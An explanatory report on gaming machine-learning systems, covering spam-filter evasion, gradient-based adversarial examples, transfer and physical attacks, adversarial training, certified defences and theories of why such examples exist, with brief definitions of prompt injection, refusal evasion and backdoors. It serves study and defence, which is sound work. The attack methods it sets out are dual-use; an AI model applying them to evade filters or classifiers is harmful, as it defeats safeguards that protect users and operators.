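# How easily machine-learning systems are gamed, and what this shows about their reliability

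## What it means to game a learned system

Machine learning is the practice of building computer programs by fitting them to examples instead of writing out their rules. The resulting programs, called learned systems, include spam filters, chatbots and the programs banks use to flag suspicious payments. For more than twenty years, computer scientists in the field of adversarial machine learning have studied how people can deliberately make learned systems fail by choosing what a system receives as input or what it learns from. Their results bear on how far anyone can rely on a system that scores well on ordinary tests once somebody has a reason to make it fail.

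### How a system learns from data

The easiest learned system to picture is a classifier, a program that sorts each input into one of a fixed set of categories. It might label an email "spam" or "legitimate", or a photograph "cat" or "dog". A classifier is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. A simple spam filter has roughly one parameter per word, while the largest models have many billions.

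Training sets these numbers. The developer collects a training set of examples labeled with the right answer, such as emails that their recipients have marked as spam or not, and picks a loss, a formula that gives a single number for how wrong the classifier's answers are on those examples. The developer wants parameters that make the loss small. Trying combinations at random would take far too long, so most methods use the gradient, a list of how fast the loss would rise or fall if each parameter went up slightly. The training program computes the gradient, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. Someone can also hold the parameters fixed and use the same calculus to find which small change to an email or an image would raise the loss fastest, and many attacks start from that calculation.

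The developer tests the classifier on a test set, which consists of examples that were not used in training. The classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs it gets right. This is a fair forecast of its accuracy on new inputs as long as they come from the same source as the test set.

A language model is a learned system that predicts how a text continues, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first train it to predict the next token in very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet. They then train it further on example answers and human ratings so that it follows instructions and declines certain requests. An AI agent is software built around such a model. The software gives the model a task, scans the model's output for a command such as opening a web page or running code, carries out the command, and adds the result to the model's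 next input. Because these results include web pages, an agent's input contains a lot of text written by strangers.

### What counts as gaming

Gaming a learned system means choosing inputs, data or moves so that the system gives the output one wants, for reasons its designers did not intend. A sender who gets past a spam filter because he has stopped advertising pills has not gamed it, since the filter is letting his messages through for the reason its designers intended.

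Several US states used a face recognition service called ID.me to check the identity of people claiming benefits. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks in the second half of 2020. The figure counts attempts, not successes. People wore masks, or held up deepfakes or pictures of somebody else. The designers meant a match to depend on whose face was in front of the camera, and these people tried to get a match without meeting that condition.

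Gaming is easily confused with three other things, one of which is ordinary error. A spam filter that blocks a wedding invitation because it mentions free drinks has made a mistake, but nobody was trying to fool it. Vassilev and colleagues leave such errors out of their taxonomy, although the same weakness in a filter may well cause both accidental and deliberate failures.

Misusing a system differs from gaming it when the system works as intended. A fraudster who runs a scam letter through a translation program gets a good translation, as any user would. But if the developer has trained the system to refuse such requests and the fraudster finds a wording that gets past the refusal, that is gaming, because the refusal was part of the design. The NIST taxonomy categorises this as "misuse enablement".

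The last kind of attack targets the surrounding software. A thief who steals an administrator's password and switches the filter off does not exploit anything the filter learned. Vassilev and colleagues leave these attacks to conventional cybersecurity. The distinction is less clear with agents, because a sentence on a web page can mislead the model, and the agent can then use its tools to do the kind of damage conventional attacks do.

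### A spam filter, with numbers

Suppose a filter gives every word a weight, adds up the weights of the words in a message, and blocks any message whose total is above 0. A spam message contains two suspicious words, with weights of +2.0 and +1.5, so its total is +3.5 and the filter blocks it. The spammer then adds three words that are common in messages between colleagues, each with a weight of -1.2. The new total is 3.5 - 3.6 = -0.1, so the message passes with its sales pitch unchanged.

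The figures are invented, but the most popular spam filters of the early 2000s had this form. In a naive Bayes filter the weight of a word w comes from counting:

weight(w) = ln [ P(w | spam) / P(w | legitimate) ]

P(w | spam) is the share of spam messages that contain the word, and P(w | legitimate) is the same share for legitimate mail. A word with a weight of +2.0 appears about 7.4 times as often in spam as in legitimate mail, and one with a weight of -1.2 appears about 3.3 times as often in legitimate mail as in spam. Adding the logarithms is the same as multiplying these ratios. If spam and legitimate mail are equally common, the odds that the original message is spam are about 33 to 1, and the odds for the padded one are about 0.9 to 1.

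The arithmetic is correct, but multiplying is only valid if the words are separate pieces of evidence. The spammer's three words are a single trick that the filter counts three times. The word counts also reflect how people wrote before anyone had this filter in mind.

The spammer needed to know a few words with clearly negative weights and roughly how many of them would be enough. He could manage without the training set, the program code and the weights of his own suspicious words. A spammer unsure of the total could have added six innocent words instead of three.

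### How spam filtering raised the problem

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that nearly all methods for learning from data assume that whatever produces the data does not react to the classifier. Spammers do react, changing their mail to get past the filter. The paper formally models this contest as a game in which the spammer loses something with each change to a message and gains when the message gets through, while the filter's owner loses a little for each missed spam and much more for each legitimate message blocked.

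One of their experiments used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and the 481 spam messages sent to it. When blocking a legitimate message was counted as ten times as bad as missing a spam message, an ordinary naive Bayes filter missed 94 of the 481. When the simulated spammer could add up to 20 well-chosen words per message, it missed all 481. A second filter, designed to account for such additions, missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

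Both results depend on the strong assumption that each side knows the other's parameters. The spammer knew every weight in the filter, and the improved filter was built with exact knowledge of how the spammer would respond to the old one. The contest also did not settle over repeated rounds. Innocent words that the spammer overused came to look suspicious, so he dropped them, and a round later they looked innocent again.

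In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) called it unrealistic to assume that an attacker knows the filter perfectly. Their attacker learns about the filter by sending test messages to an account behind it and seeing which ones arrive. For filters that add up word weights, they proved that if every word change counts equally, the attacker can find a disguise that needs at most twice the minimum number of changes. The number of test messages required grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In trials on real mail, the number of changes was usually within 17% of the minimum.

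Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, measured how many words an attacker would have to add to each message to get half of the currently blocked spam through. They trained two filters on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled. One was a naive Bayes filter, and the other was a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights but chooses them together to fit the labels as well as possible. An attacker who sent no test messages and worked only from public word counts needed 112 words against naive Bayes and 149 against maximum entropy. With about 3,000 to 4,000 test messages, the attacker needed 59 and 20 words, and with more than 60,000, 29 and 9. Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried it.

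On ordinary mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than the other filter at the same rate of false alarms. But it was easier to beat for anyone who could send test messages. Its accuracy came with some very large weights, and a spammer can disguise a message by adding words with large negative weights.

The only remedy Lowd and Meek found effective was frequent retraining. After they added disguised spam to the training data, both filters blocked about as much spam as they had before the attack. But the test messages drew on the same word lists as the retraining messages. Retraining works against a spammer who finds new words only if the filter's owner is quicker, which Lowd and Meek say they assume and hope.

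### Threat models

These experiments gave very different numbers for similar filters because they assumed different attackers. A threat model states what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and a success rate means little without one. The same maximum entropy filter holds up against an attacker who adds random words to spam, but one who adds nine good words can get half of the blocked spam through.

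Vassilev and colleagues distinguish four goals an attacker may have: making a system unavailable to others, making it produce the outputs the attacker wants (an "integrity violation"), extracting private information, and, for systems that generate text or images, getting around restrictions on use. Gaming mostly concerns wrong outputs and evaded restrictions. This report leaves out attacks that steal training data or copy a model, because they show how much a system leaks rather than how easily someone can make it give the wrong answer.

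Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals, as the spammer of 2004 did. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs, as with the Hotmail test messages. Gray-box attacks fall in between; for instance, the attacker may know the model's design but not its parameters. Few real attackers have white-box access to somebody else's system, but researchers study white-box attacks because they test a system against the worst case, and because a defence that works only while attackers don't know about it may not work for long.

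What the attacker is able to change gives the most useful way of sorting attacks.

| What the attacker controls | What the attacker does | Term in Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Alters an email, an image or a request before the system processes it | Evasion; for language models, direct prompting attack |
| An opponent's moves | Plays against the system in a way that it handles badly | No separate class |
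| Text that an agent reads | Places instructions in a web page, email or document | Indirect prompt injection |
| The training data | Adds or alters examples before training, as researchers have done with spam filters | Data poisoning |
| The features that a system scores | Raises the measured quantity without improving what it stands for | No separate class |

The two gaps in the right-hand column are more a matter of scope than of substance. An opponent's moves are a kind of input, but the attacker has to act within the rules of the game and cannot edit what the system observes. Gaming a score is an old practice and often legal. Dalvi and colleagues already listed web search among their examples, where site owners rearrange pages and links to climb the rankings and search companies change the ranking formula in response. An attack can also fit more than one row. A backdoor, a planted behaviour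 that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, usually requires control of some training data and later of an input.

Discussions of such attacks often confuse four terms: accuracy, robustness, security and reliability. Accuracy is how often a system is right on ordinary inputs. Robustness is how often it stays right under the worst changes that a given threat model allows. Security is how well the whole installation, including its passwords, software and staff, withstands deliberate attack. Reliability is whether the system keeps doing what its users need under the conditions it meets in use. The Hotmail filters were accurate enough to be useful but not at all robust, and their reliability depended a good deal on whether the people sending mail were trying to evade them.

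## Small changes to an input that alter a prediction

Spammers in the early 2000s added whole words that anyone opening the message could read. An image classifier takes in far more numbers than a spam filter, and an attacker can often change its answer by altering each number very slightly. Researchers call the result an adversarial example, meaning an input that someone has deliberately changed to make a model err without changing the correct answer. Much of the research uses photographs, partly because the difference between two photographs is easy to measure.

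### Measuring the size of a change

A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, which makes 150,528 numbers. Each is a brightness from 0 to 255, and programs usually divide it by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. Write x for this list of numbers, y for the correct label and f(x) for the category the classifier picks. The attacker adds a second list of the same length, the perturbation δ. If the classifier was right about x, then x + δ is an adversarial example when

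f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the norm of the perturbation, a single number for its overall size, and ε (epsilon) is the threat model's limit on that size. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a specific wrong category t, so the first condition becomes f(x + δ) = t.

Two norms appear in most of the experiments. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Raising one value by 3 and lowering another by 4 is a change of ℓ∞ size 4 and ℓ2 size 5. Under an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, an attacker may alter every value in the image, but none by more than 8 of the 255 brightness steps.

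The limit ε stands in for the requirement that the right answer stay the same. Researchers make it small enough that an altered picture of a cat will still show a cat, and they do not check every image. The limit also excludes many changes that do not affect the right answer. For example, rotating a photograph of a cat by a few degrees changes many pixel values by far more than 8 steps, but the photograph still shows a cat.

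### The first attacks that used gradients

*Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) used gradients to disguise malicious PDF files from malware classifiers. The attacker could add content to a file but not remove any, since removing it might break the malicious code. The attack often worked even when the attacker could not inspect the classifier and instead computed the gradients on a copy trained on a small, separate collection of files.

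In the same year, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found the weakness in deep neural networks, the many-layered classifiers that had recently begun to win image recognition contests. For *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), they searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong answer. One network labelled a series of altered pictures "ostrich", including one of a school bus, although each looked the same as the original. Many people had assumed that an invisible change would not matter, because these networks did well on ordinary test images.

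### Why tiny changes add up

The search that Szegedy and colleagues used was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single calculation, which is easiest to follow for a linear score of the kind the spam filters used:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + ... + wₙxₙ

Adding δ changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + ... + wₙδₙ. Under an ℓ∞ limit, each δᵢ can be anything between -ε and +ε. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker picks +ε wherever the weight is positive and -ε wherever it is negative. Every term then contributes ε|wᵢ|, and the total shift is

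ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + ... + |wₙ|)

Suppose the image has 150,528 values, the average absolute weight is 0.01, and the attacker may change each value by one brightness step (ε = 1/255), which a viewer could not see on any screen. The attack then shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.01 / 255, or about 5.9. If the score is the logarithm of the odds, as in the spam example, this raises the predicted probability that an image with a score of -2.0 belongs to the category from 12% to 98%.

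Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If all the weights have an absolute value of 0.01 and the attacker chooses the sign of each change at random, most of the terms cancel and the typical shift is about 0.015. Choosing the signs deliberately makes the shift larger by a factor of 388, the square root of the number of inputs (150,528). A classifier can therefore pass a test with noisy pictures and still fail against an attacker. For weights of a given size, the attacker's advantage grows with the number of inputs.

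A deep network is not linear, but close to any given image its loss behaves roughly like a linear function, and the gradient supplies the weights. The fast gradient sign method therefore sets

δ = ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

where ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, with the parameters held fixed, and sign keeps only the plus or minus of each entry. The attacker needs one gradient calculation, about as much work as a developer spends on one training example. In the paper's best-known picture, a network gives "panda" a confidence of 57.7%, and after a change of 0.007 per value it gives "gibbon" 99.3%.

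### Repeating the step

One big step works only as far as the linear approximation holds. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack since Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2018) used it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh each time. (The name is a little misleading, since the attacker is climbing the loss.) It runs like this:

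1. Start from a random point within the limit around the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Set any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to the edge of the allowed range. This is the projection. Values also have to stay between 0 and 1.
5. Go back to step 2, usually somewhere between 10 and 100 times. Then start again from another random point and keep the worst result.

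For example, a pixel might start with a value of 100, with the total change limited to 8 brightness steps and each move changing the value by 2. If the random start is 103 and the gradient points towards a brighter value at every move, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts back to 108, the highest value allowed.

PGD gives an estimate of robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model gets right under every allowed perturbation. Nobody can try every perturbation, and a failed attack may just have been too weak, whereas a successful one proves that the image is vulnerable. The estimate can therefore be too high but not too low. In *RobustBench*, a public ranking of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give an example with 50 images. The model got 46 right before any attack, 29 under basic PGD, and 26 under two stronger attacks combined.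 Both stronger attacks belong to AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that the ranking uses for all its entries.

Robust accuracy can be lower under AutoAttack than under PGD even when PGD runs for many steps. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report results for four robust classifiers under 100 steps of PGD and under AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 46.5% under PGD and 42.2% under AutoAttack for the weakest classifier, and 63.9% and 62.3% for the strongest.

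### Attacking a model without access to it

These attacks require the model's gradient, which an outsider does not have. An outsider can instead use transfer, which means computing the perturbation on their own model and using it against someone else's. Szegedy and colleagues observed that their altered images often fooled networks that had a different number of layers or were trained on different examples.

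The linear case suggests why this is possible. Suppose all the weights have an absolute value of 0.01, and the target's weights agree in sign with those of the attacker's model for only 60% of the inputs. The perturbation then moves the target's score in the intended direction on 60% of the terms and in the opposite direction on 40%, which leaves a fifth of the full shift. The remaining shift is about 1.2, nearly 80 times the effect of random noise.

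*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2017) reports attacks of this kind on commercial services. The researchers uploaded handwritten digits to MetaMind, a company that trained a classifier on them and kept its internals private. They sent the classifier images, recorded its answers and used those answers to train a substitute. MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the substitute. Handwritten digits are an easy problem, and the researchers had supplied the training data. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2017) tested photographs and found that perturbations made for one model often caused errors in another, but seldom produced the particular wrong answer the attacker wanted. Designing perturbations to fool several models at once made transfer more likely.

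### Road signs and stickers

An attacker in the physical world usually has to change an object because he can't edit the pixel values that reach the classifier. A camera then records the object from varying distances and angles and in varying light, so a perturbation that depends on exact pixel values may stop working. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many simulated viewpoints and lighting conditions, and they usually don't try to make the change invisible.

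In *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) 3D-printed a toy turtle with a computed surface pattern, and a standard classifier labelled it "rifle" in 82% of their photographs. In *Adversarial Patch*, Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017) designed a colourful printed sticker that made classifiers report a toaster when it lay next to another object. Such a patch can be conspicuous because only its area is limited, and the same patch works in many scenes.

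Road signs have attracted the most attention. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign to make an image classifier label it "speed limit 45". The classifier did so in all of their stationary photographs and in 84.8% of the video frames they took from a moving car. But they had trained the classifier themselves, knew all its parameters, and gave it images cropped to the sign. The classifier did not control the car, and a complete driving system would also have to find the sign in the scene and combine many frames.

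In 2020, the security company McAfee came closest to testing a physical attack on a product. Its researchers put a short strip of black tape on a 35 mph sign, and the camera system in a 2016 Tesla read the sign as 85 mph. The cruise control sped the car up until the driver braked. A newer version of the camera did not make the mistake. Physical attacks can therefore work on real products, at least old ones, but these experiments don't show that anyone has used them to cause harm on the road. Nick Frosst, then a researcher at Google Brain, pointed out that someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can take the sign down.

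### Training on attacks

The defence that has lasted best is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model throughout its training and fits it to the attacked images with their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack. Madry and colleagues stated the general problem as a minimum over a maximum:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

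The attacker solves the inner part, finding the perturbation with the highest loss for fixed parameters θ. The developer solves the outer part, choosing parameters that make this highest loss low on average. In practice, the training program runs PGD on each batch of images, then adjusts the parameters on the perturbed images in the usual way. For a linear score, the attacker reduces the right answer's margin by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so training pushes the weights towards smaller values.

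A low value of the whole expression would guarantee robustness if the inner maximum were exact, but PGD finds only an approximate maximum. Madry and colleagues checked how much this mattered by starting the attack from 100,000 random points around individual images. The final losses were close together, which suggests, but does not prove, that a gradient attack would have trouble finding a much higher loss.

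Adversarial training takes more computing time than ordinary training. With seven PGD steps per image, which Madry and colleagues used for small photographs, it needs about eight gradient calculations for every one in ordinary training. Faster versions use a single step, but these can fail badly. *SORA* (2026) compares two of them on medical images of tissue, under a limit of 8/255. An earlier method reached 74.86% accuracy on unaltered images but only 1.90% on attacked ones, while the paper's own method reached 84.88% and 35.54%.

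### Defences that only hid the gradient

Many other defences looked strong because they disrupted the attacker's gradient calculation. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to one of a few levels before the classifier processes the image. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero and PGD can't use it to choose how to change the image. But the classifier itself may be as easy to fool as before.

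In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined the nine defences without proofs of robustness that ICLR, a leading conference, had accepted that year. They report that seven relied on hidden gradients, and that new attacks broke six of these completely and one partially. The attacks were fairly simple. If a step such as rounding blocks the gradient, the attacker still runs the model with that step but treats it as a smooth function when computing the gradient. If a defence adds randomness, the attacker averages the gradient over many runs.

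These are adaptive attacks, built with knowledge of the particular defence, and they take skilled people a lot of time. Croce and colleagues wanted a ranking that mostly didn't need them, so they restrict which models they accept. A model must in general have non-zero gradients, must give the same output each time for the same input, and must not run an optimisation while making a prediction. They make an exception for defences with concrete provable guarantees.

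Even so, some scores on the leaderboard had to be lowered. One defence added a block to an existing robust network and scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. According to RobustBench, its score fell to 64.20% when evaluators also tried perturbations computed on the underlying network. Four of the 98 defended models in the main ranking are less than 2% accurate under the standard attack, though three of those four are more than 90% accurate on unaltered inputs.

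### Guarantees

Certified defences come with a proof that no perturbation below a certain size can change the classifier's answer. The most widely applicable is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The program makes many copies of the image, adds different random noise to each, runs the classifier on all of them and returns the most common answer.

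Suppose the noise has standard deviation σ, the winning category comes up with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer cannot change for any perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) - Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The idea behind the proof is that moving the image slightly also moves the cloud of noisy copies slightly. The old and new clouds overlap so much that the vote can shift only by a limited amount, whatever the classifier inside does. The program has to estimate the probabilities by sampling, so the guarantee holds with high confidence and not with certainty, and it costs thousands of runs per image.

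On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of the test images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. This radius is small, since a change of that size spread evenly over an image's 150,528 values would alter each by a third of one brightness step. The usual ℓ∞ test on ImageNet allows every value to change by up to four steps, which gives an ℓ2 norm of up to about 6.1.

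Robustness has been proven for some models at the larger ℓ∞ limits, but the methods that make this possible have reduced accuracy considerably. The main RobustBench ranking includes one model with 32.24% provable robust accuracy at 8/255. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy is known to within half a percentage point. Its clean accuracy is only 44.73%.

### How robust image classifiers are in 2026

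RobustBench is the best place to follow progress. It ranks models mainly on CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories, and also on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. The table gives the top entry in each ranking, with an ordinary model for comparison where the site lists one. The CIFAR-10 figures for ℓ∞ are from April 2026.

| Test | Limit on the perturbation | Ordinary model, clean / robust | Top-ranked model, clean / robust |
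|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 94.78% / 0% | 93.68% / 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 94.78% / 0% | 95.54% / 84.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | not listed | 75.22% / 42.66% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 76.52% / 0% | 78.62% / 59.68% |

A classifier that gets about 95 of 100 ordinary pictures right gets none right when an attacker with full access may change each value by 8 steps (the zeros in the third column). Adversarial training has recovered much of the lost accuracy. Madry and colleagues' 2018 model scores 44.04% on the first test, about 30 points below the current leader. But even with the leader, an attacker can flip about a fifth of the correct answers, and more than two-fifths on CIFAR-100.

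Some of the progress came from scale. The leading model's training data included 300 million synthetic images, while the original CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images. The smaller networks that many researchers use score well below it. For one of these networks, *Robust Alignment* (2026) reports that an established method achieves 81.11% clean and 50.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and 54.10% and 25.16% on CIFAR-100.

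The ranking has also slowed down. Its most recent model dates from 2024, according to Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026), which is mainly about how much clean accuracy robust models give up. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust model on CIFAR-10, with an AutoAttack score of 75.28%. An adaptive attack has since reduced its robust accuracy to 73.10%, which puts it second.

Newer and more general models are not robust by default. CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches pictures with text, can sort photographs into categories it was never specifically trained on. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026) tested undefended CLIP on eight collections of images and reports an average accuracy of 61.4% without an attack, and 0.0% on every collection under 100 steps of PGD at 4/255. The paper's own defence keeps 68.93% accuracy on pictures of pets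 at that limit, although its training used perturbations of at most 1/255. That result will be impressive if it holds up under stronger tests. The evaluation used only two of AutoAttack's four attacks, and given the history of such defences, it would be sensible to wait for a test with attacks designed specifically against this one.

### Perturbations the training left out

Every figure in the table applies only to attacks that stay within the limit the developer trained for. Adversarial training lowers the model's loss on changes within that limit but does not directly constrain how the model responds to changes outside it.

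Croce and colleagues report that an ordinary model correctly classified 74.4% of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the heaviest artificial fog, while three adversarially trained models correctly classified 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. The fog was a kind of change that their training had not included, and no attacker was involved.

Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training. Croce and colleagues say that it helps on average across the many kinds of damage in the CIFAR-10 test, such as blur and noise. One ℓ∞-trained model in their table averages 82.82% accuracy, against 73.46% for the ordinary model, but it is also a much larger network and was trained on extra data. The benefit is less clear on ImageNet, where an ordinary network averages 39.48% on damaged images and a wider, ℓ∞-trained one averages 36.09%.

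*MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended models against nine types of attack, each at 20 strengths. These included attacks bounded by several norms, small spatial distortions and changes of colour. Average robustness over the 180 combinations of type and strength had improved with newer defences, but against the worst attack all 16 models did worse than random guessing. An attacker who can choose the type of change will pick the most damaging one, so worst-case performance is more useful than the average for judging security.

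Some design choices can also improve robustness to kinds of change that a model was not trained to resist. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced the first stage of their networks, which cuts the image into separate patches, with a short series of convolutions, which process overlapping regions. Together with changes to the training, this raised robustness under the ℓ∞ limit they trained for, and raised it even more under limits they had not trained for, on the ℓ2 norm and on the ℓ1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes). All three norms measure changes to pixel values, and a model that is robust under all of them may still fail when somebody tilts the picture or changes its colours.

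## Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers have known how to make adversarial examples for deep networks since 2013, but they still disagree about why nearly every image classifier has them. If the cause is a defect in training, better training should remove it without reducing accuracy. But if classifiers rely on real patterns that happen to be easy to alter, making them robust may mean giving up some accuracy.

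### Too linear a response

Goodfellow and colleagues blamed linearity, since many tiny changes in the right direction add up to a large shift in the score.

*High Dimensional Spaces, Deep Learning and Adversarial Examples* (2018) rightly objects that the score of an unaltered image also grows with the number of inputs, so a small shift need not overturn it. The effect depends on the size of each change compared with the evidence each input carries. If a picture is either all black or all white, and the colour decides the category, changing every pixel by 8 of 255 brightness steps won't fool a sensible linear score, however many pixels there are. But the paper also claims to prove that linear models don't suffer from adversarial examples at all under the usual limits. This goes too far, because a linear classifier worked through below loses almost all its accuracy to a small shift.

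A second problem with the linear explanation is that attacks that take many small steps do better in practice than attacks that take one large step, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. If a network's response were exactly linear, one full-sized step would already be the best attack under an ℓ∞ limit, and repeating it would add nothing. Linearity is probably part of the explanation, but the curvature of the network's response must matter too.

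### The geometry of high-dimensional space

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) looked for a cause that would apply to any classifier, linear or not. They invented a task in which each input is a list of 500 numbers, treated as a point in 500-dimensional space. Each point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre, of radius 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to tell which.

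Researchers trained a network on 50 million points to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on. They tested it on 20 million new points and found no errors. An attack still found errors, even when the researchers kept each altered point on its original sphere so that the right answer could not change. On the inner sphere, a random point was on average only 0.18 away from the nearest error. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart.

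Suppose a classifier gets a share μ of the inner sphere wrong, in n dimensions. Gilmer and colleagues proved that the average distance to the nearest error can't exceed roughly

Φ⁻¹(1 - μ) / √n

where Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve conversion as in randomized smoothing. With n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33 / 22.4, or about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to one in ten million only raises it to about 0.23.

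Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, whichever point is the pole. A classifier's errors are farthest from the other points when they all sit in a cap around one pole. But in 500 dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface of a sphere of radius 1 reaches down to a height of 0.10 above the equator, so even then most points are close to an error.

Adversarial examples are avoidable even on this task. Gilmer and colleagues also trained a network that suited the task because it added up squared inputs. When it received new examples throughout training, it learned a perfect solution. With only a million examples, it again made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its 500 coefficients were outside the range that a perfect classifier needs. The errors in these coefficients cancelled out on typical points, but an attack could find points where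 they didn't. When the researchers started the network at a perfect solution and continued training, the average loss fell, yet adversarial examples appeared after 1,000 steps.

This result may carry over only partly to photographs. On the spheres, the networks came close to the theoretical limit, so the error rate largely determined how vulnerable they were. On CIFAR-10, the top-ranked robust model makes slightly more errors on ordinary pictures than the standard model, yet it is far harder to fool. The error rate alone therefore can't explain why ordinary image classifiers are so easy to fool. The limit is also much looser in fewer dimensions. Salvatore and colleagues estimate that the natural images of one category span only about 20 dimensions, and on a 20-dimensional sphere, an error rate of 1% would allow an average distance to the nearest error of about half the radius.

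Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, start from that small number. If natural images occupy a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images, many directions lead off it. A classifier that is accurate on the surface can still make errors just off it, where it had no training examples. This fits the noise-like look of many perturbations, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the attack on the spheres found errors on the data surface itself.

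### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes that a fooled classifier has often learned something true about the data. If photographs of cats tend to contain a faint texture that people don't notice, the classifier will use it, because training favours any pattern that lowers the loss. An attacker can then erase or imitate the texture with a very small perturbation.

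For two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = -1, they define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

average of y × f(x) > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has done their worst:

average of [ min over allowed δ of y × f(x + δ) ] > 0

A useful, non-robust feature helps a model predict the correct label, but small changes to the input can make it misleading. Ilyas told Communications of the ACM that a floppy ear still indicates a dog after small changes to the pixels, while a faint pattern is easy to hide or replace with one from another category.

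Their main experiment tests whether perturbations contain such features. On CIFAR-10, it runs like this:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the training photographs.
2. Pick a target category for each training photograph, for example "cat" for a photograph of a dog.
3. Add a small perturbation that makes the classifier give the target as its answer.
4. Label the altered photograph with the target. To a person, it is a picture of a dog with the wrong label.
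5. Train a new classifier from scratch on these altered, relabelled photographs only.
6. Test the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered test photographs with their correct labels.

With targets picked at random, the new classifier got 63.3% of the test photographs right. Guessing would get 10%, and a classifier trained on the original data got 95.3%.

In a harder version, every category had one fixed target, so all the dogs, for instance, were labelled "cat". The visible shapes then consistently pointed to the wrong label, and a classifier that learned from them would get nearly every ordinary photograph wrong. The classifier trained on this data got 43.7% right. On a restricted version of ImageNet, accuracy was 87.9% with the easier version and 64.4% with the harder one, against 96.6% with the original data.

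In the fixed-target version, the perturbations were the only thing in the photographs that could help the second classifier on the test. The perturbation that turned "dog" into "cat" must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats. If it had only exploited a quirk of the first classifier, the second classifier would have learned that quirk and failed on ordinary photographs.

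Ilyas and colleagues also rebuilt each training image to keep the features that an adversarially trained classifier used and remove, as far as possible, all other informative features. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images produced a classifier with good accuracy that was also fairly robust. Since the training method was standard, the vulnerability of ordinary classifiers must depend partly on the data.

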